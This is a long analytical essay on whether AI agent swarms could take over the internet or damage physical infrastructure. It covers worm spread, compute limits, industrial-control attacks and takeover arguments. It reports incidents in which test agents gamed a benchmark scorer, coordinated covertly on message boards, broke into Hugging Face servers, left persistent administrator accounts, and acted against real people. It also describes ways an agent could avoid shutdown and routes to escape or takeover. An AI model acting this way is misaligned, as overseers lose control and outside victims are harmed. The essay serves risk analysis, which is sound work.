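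Every machine received the update directly from a supplier its owner trusted. No machine passed the fault to another, so R did not affect how far the fault spread. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because staff often had to repair the computers one at a time.

An attacker would find this harder to do on purpose, because they would have to break into the supplier and get malicious code past its checks undetected. A crashed computer is also useless to a botnet, so the incident is little evidence of how many machines an attacker could control, as opposed to disrupt. Still, it shows that an attack can reach millions of different machines without the slow work of compromising each one separately. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that AI agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have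 a global effect.

AI agents may already have tried something similar. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May 2026. RubyGems distributes software packages that programmers worldwide build into their own products. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there.

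### When the program that spreads is a large AI model

Slammer was 404 bytes long, but a large AI model is billions of times bigger. The biggest open-weight models, which anyone can download, have around a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, the parameters take up a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a machine needs at least 13 of them to hold such a model.

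Having to copy the model to each new machine would slow the worm but not stop it. If each infected machine copied the model to one new machine every 2.2 hours, as a gigabit connection allows, the worm would grow from one machine to 75,000 in about a day and a half. Finding 75,000 machines that can run the model would be harder. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hürriyet Daily News that the current smart models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them.

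The worm could split the model between ordinary computers, but each agent would then run very slowly. If each computer had 16 gigabytes of memory, the worm would need about 63 of them, and every token would have to pass through them all in turn. If each transfer took 20 milliseconds, one token would take about 1.3 seconds and a million tokens about two weeks. The group could work on many pieces of text at once, so its total output might still be substantial.

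Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its owner little once the devices are hijacked, whereas a swarm of AI agents constantly needs models and computing power. If the attacker uses a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch for misuse and cut off access. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model, but someone still has to pay for the computing. Lee said that either way, the swarm faces a clear constraint that botnets have never had.

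An agent could make itself harder to shut down in several ways. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, described one in Hürriyet Daily News. An agent could arrange to run on a cloud provider's computers, paid for with money it had obtained or by a customer who did not know it was there. The company that built the model could then no longer switch it off. The cloud provider still could, but only if it noticed the agent, so a shutdown would be less likely.

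Attackers can also accept a weaker model. Sabin reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has seen criminals switch to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, discussed with ChinaTalk how states could turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons through further training. Some useful models are fairly small. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, the weaker model in the dispute over the OpenBSD flaw, fits on one H100 GPU.

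The most practical option might be to keep the model in a data centre, where a few hundred agents could find flaws and write exploits. An ordinary program of a few kilobytes could then spread and report back, so the hijacked machines would not need special chips. The cost would depend mostly on how many kinds of system the agents had to break into. At $85 for a 100-million-token run, running an agent against each of a million machines would cost $85 million. A thousand runs, enough for many tries at each of several common products, would cost $85,000.

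| Where the model runs | Main obstacle | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| On hijacked machines, as a full-size copy | Few machines can hold it | Owners of those machines |
| On hijacked devices, as a small model | The model is less capable | Owners, or makers who can update the devices |
| In rented or stolen cloud accounts | Someone has to pay, knowingly or not | The cloud provider |
| In one place, directing ordinary malware | The agents depend on a few computers and connections | Whoever runs those computers, or blocks the malware's instructions |

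Frontier models' need for data centres would therefore limit a model that copies itself everywhere much more than one that directs ordinary malware. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas told CBS News that criminals will not pose this danger until they have enough dedicated computing for long enough. A cheaper model or a large ransom could remove that practical constraint.

### What agents have done on live networks

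The agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's computers in a data centre. The hijacked servers ran a small program that took instructions from the agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack grew. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand complete records of what agents had done.

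On 8 July, OpenAI started tests with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had mistakenly given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. While the attack was growing, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined in.

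The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. The small amount of damage is therefore weak evidence about what a swarm would do if told to cause damage.

Several conditions made the attack possible. OpenAI says it ran the agents without the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to measure their full ability. The main model was a research prototype trained to persist and to work with other agents. A service that supplied software packages connected agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. Previously unknown flaws in that service let the agents reach the internet, where they found the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

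The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access on several groups of servers. By the end of the attack, they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of source code.

OpenAI was much slower. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were already misusing the package service during an ExploitGym test, but the staff decided to let the test continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

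The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the tests. By then the attack had been over for a week. Wijk and colleagues attribute its decline to a lack of useful results and to many agents, including the main coordinators, reaching the end of their scheduled runs. OpenAI had the leash that Lee describes and could have switched the agents off at any time, but it took nine days to discover that they had broken into Hugging Face.

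Some of what the agents left behind remained after their runs were ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found key material from the earlier activity in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuild a whole group of servers. An attack may therefore continue without the agents that started it, much as Conficker outlasted its controllers.

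AISI had a smaller incident in the same month, when it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included sending malicious files to real people and leaving behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

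AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so they did not escape from anything. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which says that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the last day and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

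In both cases, most of the delay came before anybody knew what the agents were doing, and shutting them down after that was fairly quick. In the worm model, that delay sets the number of attempts each compromised machine can make. If an attacker makes attempts at a steady rate, finding the attacker in one day instead of nine cuts R by a factor of nine, which would stop any outbreak with an R below 9.

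Agents have also stayed unnoticed on other people's websites. Franzen describes a little-used German programmers' wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They traded answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. These cases show that agents can coordinate in public for some time before anyone works out what they are doing, although posting on a message board is not the same as running a botnet.

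Saxe told ChinaTalk that basic, well-known security practices would have stopped the incidents in the laboratories. Misra called the security of the test environments "extremely lax". They are probably right, so these incidents are poor evidence that agents could escape from a careful company. But Saxe expects containment to get harder as training runs grow and models improve. Researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Companies with weak security are also common, and an attacker can choose among them.

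### Could a swarm take "the entire internet"?

Amodei bases his warning on the Hugging Face attack. The swarm attacked targets unrelated to its task, and some agents sacrificed their own results for the group. He thinks a more capable swarm with similar misalignment (goals or behaviour its developers did not intend) could have caused catastrophic damage. He also thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He derives his forecast of 6 to 12 months from these two claims.

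Wijk and colleagues' findings support much of Amodei's description of the swarm. Hacking ability has also risen quickly. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, which a botnet must do to persist. Amodei doesn't estimate how many machines a swarm could take or how quickly their owners would take them back.

Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, called the claim "not a credible warning", Johnson reports, because it doesn't explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape the police. The attack may still be possible, and it may be sensible not to publish these details. But without any of them nobody can check the figure of 6 to 12 months, so it should carry much less weight than the observation that agents have already attacked a company without being asked to.

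Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, thinks that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible and expensive, even for AI agents. She told Sabin that "the more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally", and how feasible a takeover is depends heavily on that definition.

A literal takeover would mean controlling nearly all of the around 20 billion connected devices. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled what was probably the largest botnet ever, which had used 19 million internet addresses, about a thousandth of the number of devices. A literal takeover would also need working exploits for almost every kind of system, including those that are switched off or disconnected most of the time.

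It would also need a very large R. If owners keep removing the worm without fixing the flaw, the model requires an R of 2 for the worm to hold half of the vulnerable machines and an R of 100 for it to hold 99%. In practice, owners also fix flaws, especially when their machines stop working. Physics and mathematics don't rule out a literal takeover, but the variety of systems and defenders' responses make it very unlikely by September 2027, when Amodei's 12 months end.

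A botnet of tens of millions of devices is a much more modest goal. Criminals have come close without AI, and many cheap devices never receive updates. Agents that wrote exploits for dozens of products could make such a botnet larger and harder to dismantle, since they could replace an exploit as soon as a maker blocked it. Whether they could keep it for months is uncertain, because network operators and police would look for the computers controlling it.

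Disrupting widely used services takes even fewer machines. Mirai had about 600,000 devices at its peak, and CrowdStrike's mistake affected less than 1% of Windows computers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. Hürriyet Daily News notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. Serious disruption of this kind is plausible within Amodei's 12 months, and people who direct AI agents seem at least as likely to cause it as agents that escape from a test.

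| Meaning of "take over" | What it would require | Likelihood by September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Control nearly all of some 20 billion devices and keep them | Exploits for almost every system, and a very high R for months | Very unlikely |
| Control tens of millions of devices for weeks or longer | Exploits for many neglected products, and hidden or replaceable control computers | Possible; close precedents without AI |
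| Disrupt services that millions of people rely on for days | A shared supplier, or a botnet about the size of Mirai | Plausible; both have happened without AI agents |

Aguirre defends the stronger claim, telling CBS News that "in principle, yes, AI could take over the internet". He compared rogue agents to an invasive species that displaces what lives in an ecosystem. The comparison is partly fair, since an invasive species doesn't need a plan or a central command. But invasive species are also limited by food and habitat, and large models are similarly limited by computing power, as Thickstun argues. The comparison works better for small models that can run on ordinary devices.

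Thickstun said in September that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic with evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Anthropic's later experiments with pooled cheap devices provide some of that evidence. They weaken the claim that ordinary hardware is useless to AI, but they don't show a frontier model spreading or surviving while defenders try to remove it.

Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all had disruptions in November 2026. Investigators traced the FAA's problem to the installation of a router, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity. Officials and the companies have reported no evidence of malicious activity. Some people took the failures for the start of what Amodei had described. IBTimes UK reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, said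 an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks.

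## Tracing the path from computers to physical effects

A worm could take over a million office computers without being able to open a single valve. Separate computers, called industrial control systems, run equipment such as pumps, turbines and power lines. Before a break-in can move or break something, four conditions usually have to hold:

1. The attacker has a network path to the control system, or a person who will carry malicious software to it.
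2. The attacker knows the particular process well enough to choose commands that would do harm.
3. No mechanical safety device prevents the harm.
4. Operators cannot quickly undo the effect by hand.

Commands alone can wreck machinery. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator that way in a test called Aurora. But they owned the generator and knew exactly how it worked.

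### Five attacks on physical equipment

The Stuxnet software, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The control system there had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the software in on a USB drive, perhaps unknowingly. Lack of a connection therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, so its makers must have known the equipment in detail. Developing it took about five years, according to *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021). Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but replaced them within months.

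Acquiring process knowledge also took up most of the preparation for the first Ukrainian power cut. Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, began trying to break into Ukrainian power companies in May 2014. It reached their control systems after about five months, then needed another 14 months to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 it disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to 230,000 people. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it.

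Sandworm spent the next year working on software that could, in theory, cause lasting damage by disabling devices that protect electrical equipment. On 17 December 2016, the software cut power to part of Kyiv. However, the hackers had misunderstood how the equipment communicated, so the part meant to cause lasting damage never worked. Operators, who had learned from the first attack, restored power in 75 minutes.

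In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are separate computers that shut a plant down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Disabling them would remove one of the protections against an explosion but would not cause one. The hackers had reportedly been in the company's network since 2014. Their software, known as Triton, contained an error that made the controllers shut down part of the plant in June and again in August, but nobody was hurt.

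The safeguard that Triton reached was a computer. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, and no message can change the spring. But the valve protects only against excess pressure, and a plant can suffer expensive damage at pressures too low to open it.

The most serious publicly documented attack on energy equipment in 2025 took place in Poland on 29 December. Hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They had been inside the heating plant's network for months, and they left some of the farms' control equipment unusable. According to CERT Polska, the national response team, the farms lost contact with the network operators but kept generating electricity, and the heating plant kept running.

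| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 5 years | Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges | Replacements within months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | 6 hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | 12 more months | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes |
| Triton, 2017 | Reportedly about 3 years | Two shutdowns | The plant restarted both times |
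| Poland, 2025 | Months, at the heating plant | Farms lost remote control; no power cut | Some equipment needed replacing |

Lohn notes that many people consider the effects of cyberattacks so far small and reversible. The table supports this view, but the limited effects may reflect the attackers' motives as much as the difficulty of causing greater harm. The attackers were mostly governments, which had reasons to avoid killing large numbers of people in another country.

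The four conditions also apply only to an attacker who wants to command machinery. Stopping machinery can be much easier. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its own computer systems in September 2025 to contain an attack, and its factories produced no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit, put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. There is no public evidence that the hackers reached the factories' machinery, but a modern factory can't run for long without the systems that order parts and track cars.

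### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains the modest results of state hacking with a "subversive trilemma". Hackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to worsen the other two. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the hijacked system and the effects of hijacking it.

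The trade-off arises because hackers work in secret, through systems that others designed. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes and the victim is more likely to detect them. If they aim for a larger effect, they need wider access, which also makes detection more likely. If they want to be sure of the result, they must prepare for longer or attack fewer targets. Stuxnet combined high intensity with careful control, but it was extremely slow.

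Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations in Ukraine, including the two power cuts and a May 2014 attack on the election commission's computers. The hackers prepared that attack in two or three months but overlooked the commission's backups. Staff had the system running again within about 20 hours, before the vote.

The other two make the best comparison, because they used largely the same code. In 2017, Sandworm spent six months preparing NotPetya, which destroyed data and spread by itself. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and lowered the country's GDP that year by about 0.5%. It reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. Sandworm spent twelve months preparing its successor, BadRabbit, and limited its spread. BadRabbit affected only about 200 targets, most in Russia.

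This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, but five operations are too few to show how strong it is. The timing of the second power cut also supports the theory less than it seems to, because the 31 months of preparation Maschmeyer counts for it include the 19 he counts for the first. He takes the longer total as a sign that greater intensity requires more time. Counted separately, though, the more ambitious operation took only 12 months, presumably because the hackers could build on what they had already learned.

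Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that the verdict that cyber operations are of limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that hacking becomes less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. He judges an operation by whether it advances a government's political aims. NotPetya mostly failed by that standard, since it brought American sanctions on Russia and did not turn Ukraine away from the European Union. An attacker who simply wanted to cause damage, or an AI whose developers had lost control of it, might not mind where the damage fell, and so would not be hindered by the lack of control that made NotPetya a poor tool for Russia.

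### Which of the three AI could relax

AI could probably help most with speed. If a model did Sandworm's 14 months of study a hundred times faster, the first power cut would have taken just over five months to prepare instead of 19. Agents might shorten the remaining five months too, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in hours. However, Amdahl's law applies here too, because some of the 14 months may have been spent watching how staff ran the equipment, which a faster model couldn't speed up.

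Intensity is harder. Every plant is different, and the industrial security company Dragos judged that the technique from 2016 would be very difficult to use on many sites at once. Many agents could remove much of that difficulty by studying a hundred plants in parallel. But more targets also mean more chances of discovery. If each plant has a 2% chance of noticing an intruder in time and raising the alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 plants will. Attackers could reduce this risk by acting before anyone had investigated the first alarm.

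The case for better control is weakest. Irregular found that a model can get better at hacking without getting much better at hiding. Predicting what a physical process will do also depends on facts about the plant that may not be written down anywhere. A careful model might still have avoided the 2016 mistake, because the hackers could have checked how the equipment communicated.

AI would not remove the trilemma, but Maschmeyer states the trade-off assuming everything else stays equal. A more capable attacker would still have to choose between speed, intensity and control, but could have more of all three than Sandworm had. Maschmeyer makes an exception for hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky, and AI could make that level of skill common.

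### Results on a simulated plant

AISI tests models on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models finished AISI's corporate network attack first, even though it has 32 steps. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 failed to complete "Cooling Tower" and that no model had yet done so.

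Claude Mythos Preview had also failed, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A model can fail such an attack before it reaches the equipment. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a single success was enough to show that an update to an existing model had made the attack possible.

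As in the corporate test, the model starts with access and faces no defenders. The result is therefore evidence about whether an attacker can get from an ordinary computer to the controls and use them, which covers parts of the first two conditions. It is much weaker evidence about the other two, because a simulated pump does only what its programmers thought of, and no simulation can show whether an operator at a real plant would notice the problem and close a valve by hand.

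### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A superintelligent system might not need to watch a plant for months if it could calculate how the plant would respond. Some people go further and expect such a system to design new materials, or even microscopic machines, with little or no testing. Computational chemistry gives reason for doubt, because it is possible to know the laws of physics without being able to calculate their consequences.

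The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in a material. Solving it exactly means tracking every combination of positions the electrons could have. With N electrons and K possible positions along each of the three dimensions of space, this takes about K³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons. With only ten positions in each dimension, the calculation needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

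Physicists use approximations instead. They often want to know a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which affects the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. A fast method called LDA needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of electrons, but its answer is often wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method called GW needs computation that grows with the fourth power. A refined version of GW that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested in 2006 was still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

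The table assumes that the fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons, and that the two methods differ only in how the work grows.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

If calculations like these can't be both fast and accurate, a system would have to run experiments to build something truly new. Experiments take time, can go wrong, and give people a chance to notice.

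AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to be a counterexample. Calculating exactly how a protein folds is also hopeless, and for decades the approximations were poor. AlphaFold nevertheless predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, by learning patterns from examples instead of solving the equations.

AlphaFold supports Gwern's point that a good approximation is often enough. But it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so it replaced new experiments by making better use of old ones. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, which helps less with an artificial protein that has none. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins may be unusually easy to predict.

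More recent work weakens the sceptical argument further. In 2025, Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to supply the part of the fast method that physicists normally approximate. Its predictions of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart were nearly as accurate as experiments. Much of its training data came from calculations on small molecules that needed a lot of computing power, not from laboratories, so in this case calculation did replace some experiments. Nobody knows how far this approach will extend to large, complicated materials, or whether a good approximation for them exists.

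Missing information is a more dependable limit. Even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation would not give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon if nobody had measured its impurities. Engineers can model a pump quite well with ordinary equations, but they can't deduce from them that one of its valves has started to stick. An attacker has to learn that from the plant's records, sensors or staff. Stuxnet's makers could presumably afford good simulations, but they reportedly tested their software on real centrifuges anyway.

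### Money, people and machines that already obey software

An attacker can also cause physical effects without attacking an industrial control system, for example by paying for them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, enough to rent a great deal of computing and hire thousands of people. However, Thickstun told CBS News that advanced chips are scarce and subject to export restrictions, and that AI agents would need human help to get many more of them.

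People can work for someone they have never met and can't identify. In 2024 Russia's Wagner group recruited a young British man, Dylan Earl, through the messaging service Telegram, and he organised an arson attack on a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. An AI could have sent the same messages. However, the police caught Earl and several accomplices, and people can also refuse. In AISI's July 2026 incident, an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it.

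Software can move some machines without a person's help. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. The researchers had to work out how to command its brakes and steering. A self-driving car or a delivery drone already contains software that controls its movement, so an intruder may only need to change the destination. As companies install more of these machines, the need for knowledge of the process, the second of the four conditions, protects less of the physical world.

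Companies may also deliberately give an AI control of equipment, so it wouldn't need to break in. Vardi told CBS News that he worries less about a takeover of the internet than about an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI. For example, a system told to test a plant's security might do so by breaking the plant.

### Would enough human-level AIs overpower humanity?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks routes like these could be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence:

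1. Developers build an AI that can do roughly anything a person can do at a computer.
2. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn or steal money, do research and acquire more computing power, so their number grows.
4. They cooperate in pursuit of aims that conflict with ours.
5. With the help of human allies, they set up a base that people can't easily shut down, and from there they build the robots or weapons they need.

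For the second step, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. These inputs are guesses, but even if the result is ten times too high, that would still leave tens of millions of copies.

The fourth step is uncertain, though less far-fetched than it was in 2022, before agents worked together against Hugging Face. The fifth step is the weakest, because until the copies can maintain their own hardware, they depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people control. A base large enough to matter would use a lot of electricity, and its suppliers would know where it was. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could win over human allies with money, threats or promises, but they would need many allies to stay loyal for a long time. This step becomes much easier if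 people have already automated most factories and armies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that humans gained theirs more through technology than through better brains. A highly capable AI therefore isn't automatically powerful. It also needs access, money and permission to act, which people can withhold. They conclude that society can limit an AI's power without limiting its intelligence, for example by restricting what it may do, monitoring it and installing automatic shut-offs. People can also use AI tools to increase their own abilities.

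Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI will have only the power people choose to give it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to Hugging Face's servers that nobody had given them. Competing companies may also give AI more control than is wise, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the cost of failures to slow this in dangerous industries.

For now, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about heavy machinery. Relief valves and hand-operated switches work just as well however intelligent the attacker is, and most power stations still need people to run and repair them. Karnofsky's argument gets stronger each time a company replaces those people with software or removes a manual control to save money. The disagreement depends largely on how much of the physical economy could keep running, and repair itself, without human workers. That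 share is still small, but physics does not prevent it from growing.

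## Testing whether a capability gain changes the kind of risk

Replacing a power station's staff with software increases the risk from a cyberattack, but how much depends on how we measure risk. The usual measure is likelihood times harm, so a firm with a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. This makes dangers easy to compare, but it is an average, and very different situations can have the same average.

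If 1,000 such firms have independent losses, ten of them suffer a loss in an average year, for a total of $100 million. The variance of one firm's loss is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($10 million)². Variances of independent losses add up, so the standard deviation of the total is about $31 million. The total therefore falls between about $70 million and $130 million in most years, and the chance that it exceeds $300 million in a given year is less than one in a million.

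Now suppose all 1,000 firms run the same program, and the 1% is the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it and hits every firm at once. The expected total is still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the other year the firms lose $10 billion.

An insurer that charged each firm $200,000 would collect $200 million a year. If losses were independent, claims would exceed premiums in only about one year in 670. With the shared flaw, a single bad year would use up 50 years of premiums. The two situations look equally risky if judged only by likelihood times harm.

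### When more becomes different

The idea that a difference of degree can become a difference of kind is older than computing. Its best-known scientific statement is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen atom slips through the base by a quantum effect and turns the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out a tenth as often. Nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, do so. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never turns inside out, so it stays left-handed or right-handed.

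The same laws govern all four molecules, and there is no exact size at which handedness begins. Still, a chemist has to know whether a sugar is left- or right-handed, while the question makes no sense for ammonia over any appreciable time. Anderson also pointed out that knowing the laws may not be enough to predict such changes. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they managed to do it.

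This shows only that a gain in hacking ability could change the kind of risk without any new ingredient, not that any particular gain does.

Bruce Schneier has applied the same idea to AI. In *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, he looks at speed, scale, scope and sophistication for places where "changes in degree result in changes of kind". His blog post *How AI Will Change Democracy* gives the example of share trading. He says the problem with trading programs is their speed, not that they trade better than people, and he considers high-speed trading fundamentally different from human trading.

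Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of the four dimensions to be useful to an attacker. They expected agents to excel in all four eventually, which they thought might tip the balance completely in attackers' favour.

Claims that AI creates a different kind of risk are easy to overstate. Schneier on Security's *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022) reports a talk in which Schneier called AI hacking "a difference in kind" that would end with AI systems hacking one another and humans becoming collateral damage. He then admitted to "a bit of hyperbole".

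Schneier's four dimensions suggest where to look for a change in the kind of risk, but they don't establish whether one has occurred. Five questions can help determine this. A yes to any of the first four, or a no to the last, is enough to show that the kind of risk has changed.

### Is there a route to harm that nobody had before, at any price?

The price matters because AI often lowers the price of things a government could already buy. As far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows, nobody can read a recorded message protected by RSA-2048 without stealing a key, however much they spend. A large enough quantum computer would make that possible, as would a practical shortcut against the full version of AES.

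Good evidence of a different kind of risk would be a working attack on something that rich and skilled attackers had wanted to break but could not. It is hard to establish that earlier attackers could not break it, because governments keep their successes secret. The lack of a public precedent is therefore only weak evidence that a route of attack is new.

The most common false positive is an achievement that is new only for AI. When Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, it did what a human expert could do in about 20 hours. The attack on HAWK is harder to classify, because human experts had missed the weakness. But even if each of the 2⁶⁴ steps in the older attack took a million arithmetic operations, 10,000 H100 chips could have done them all in about three weeks, which a government could probably have afforded already.

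Cameron Brown and Daniel Carr of the insurer Ariel Re take a similar view of Mythos in Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss*. They call it an acceleration of existing trends rather than a "qualitative break", because it leaves less time to respond to familiar attacks but does not make new ones possible. The public evidence supports them on this first question.

### Has a scarce input stopped limiting attacks?

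Expert labour is the obvious candidate for a capability gain that changes the kind of risk. Schneier, Adkins and Evron expect AI to turn rare expertise into a commodity. Lohn notes that scaling up expertise can have different effects from scaling up basic competence, because expertise sets the strongest attackers apart.

The price of an attack can be a poor guide to whether a capability gain changes the kind of risk. Suppose a break-in takes an expert 20 hours at $150 an hour, or $3,000, while a model costs $850 per attempt and succeeds three times in ten, or about $2,800 per success. The price has hardly changed. But an attacker who wanted 10,000 break-ins would need about 100 experts working for a year, and experts are hard to find and slow to train. With the model, the attacker would need $28 million and enough chips. If money alone can buy more attacks, expertise no longer limits how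 many an attacker can carry out.

One sign that a capability gain has changed the kind of risk would be untrained people carrying out attacks that used to need a skilled team. Schneier and his co-authors describe a criminal who used Claude in 2025 to enter networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much to demand. A single case doesn't show how many others could do the same. A sustained rise in sophisticated attacks on small firms would be better evidence, because those firms were rarely worth an expert's time.

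A false positive occurs when some other input was the real limit. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, and phone calls that tricked employees accounted for 11%. Free exploits would not have changed how most of these intrusions began. Brown and Carr add that attackers have rarely been short of systems they could break into, but have been short of ones worth breaking into. A gang that can collect and launder ransoms from 100 victims a year gains little from being able to break into 10,000.

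### Has a process crossed a tipping point?

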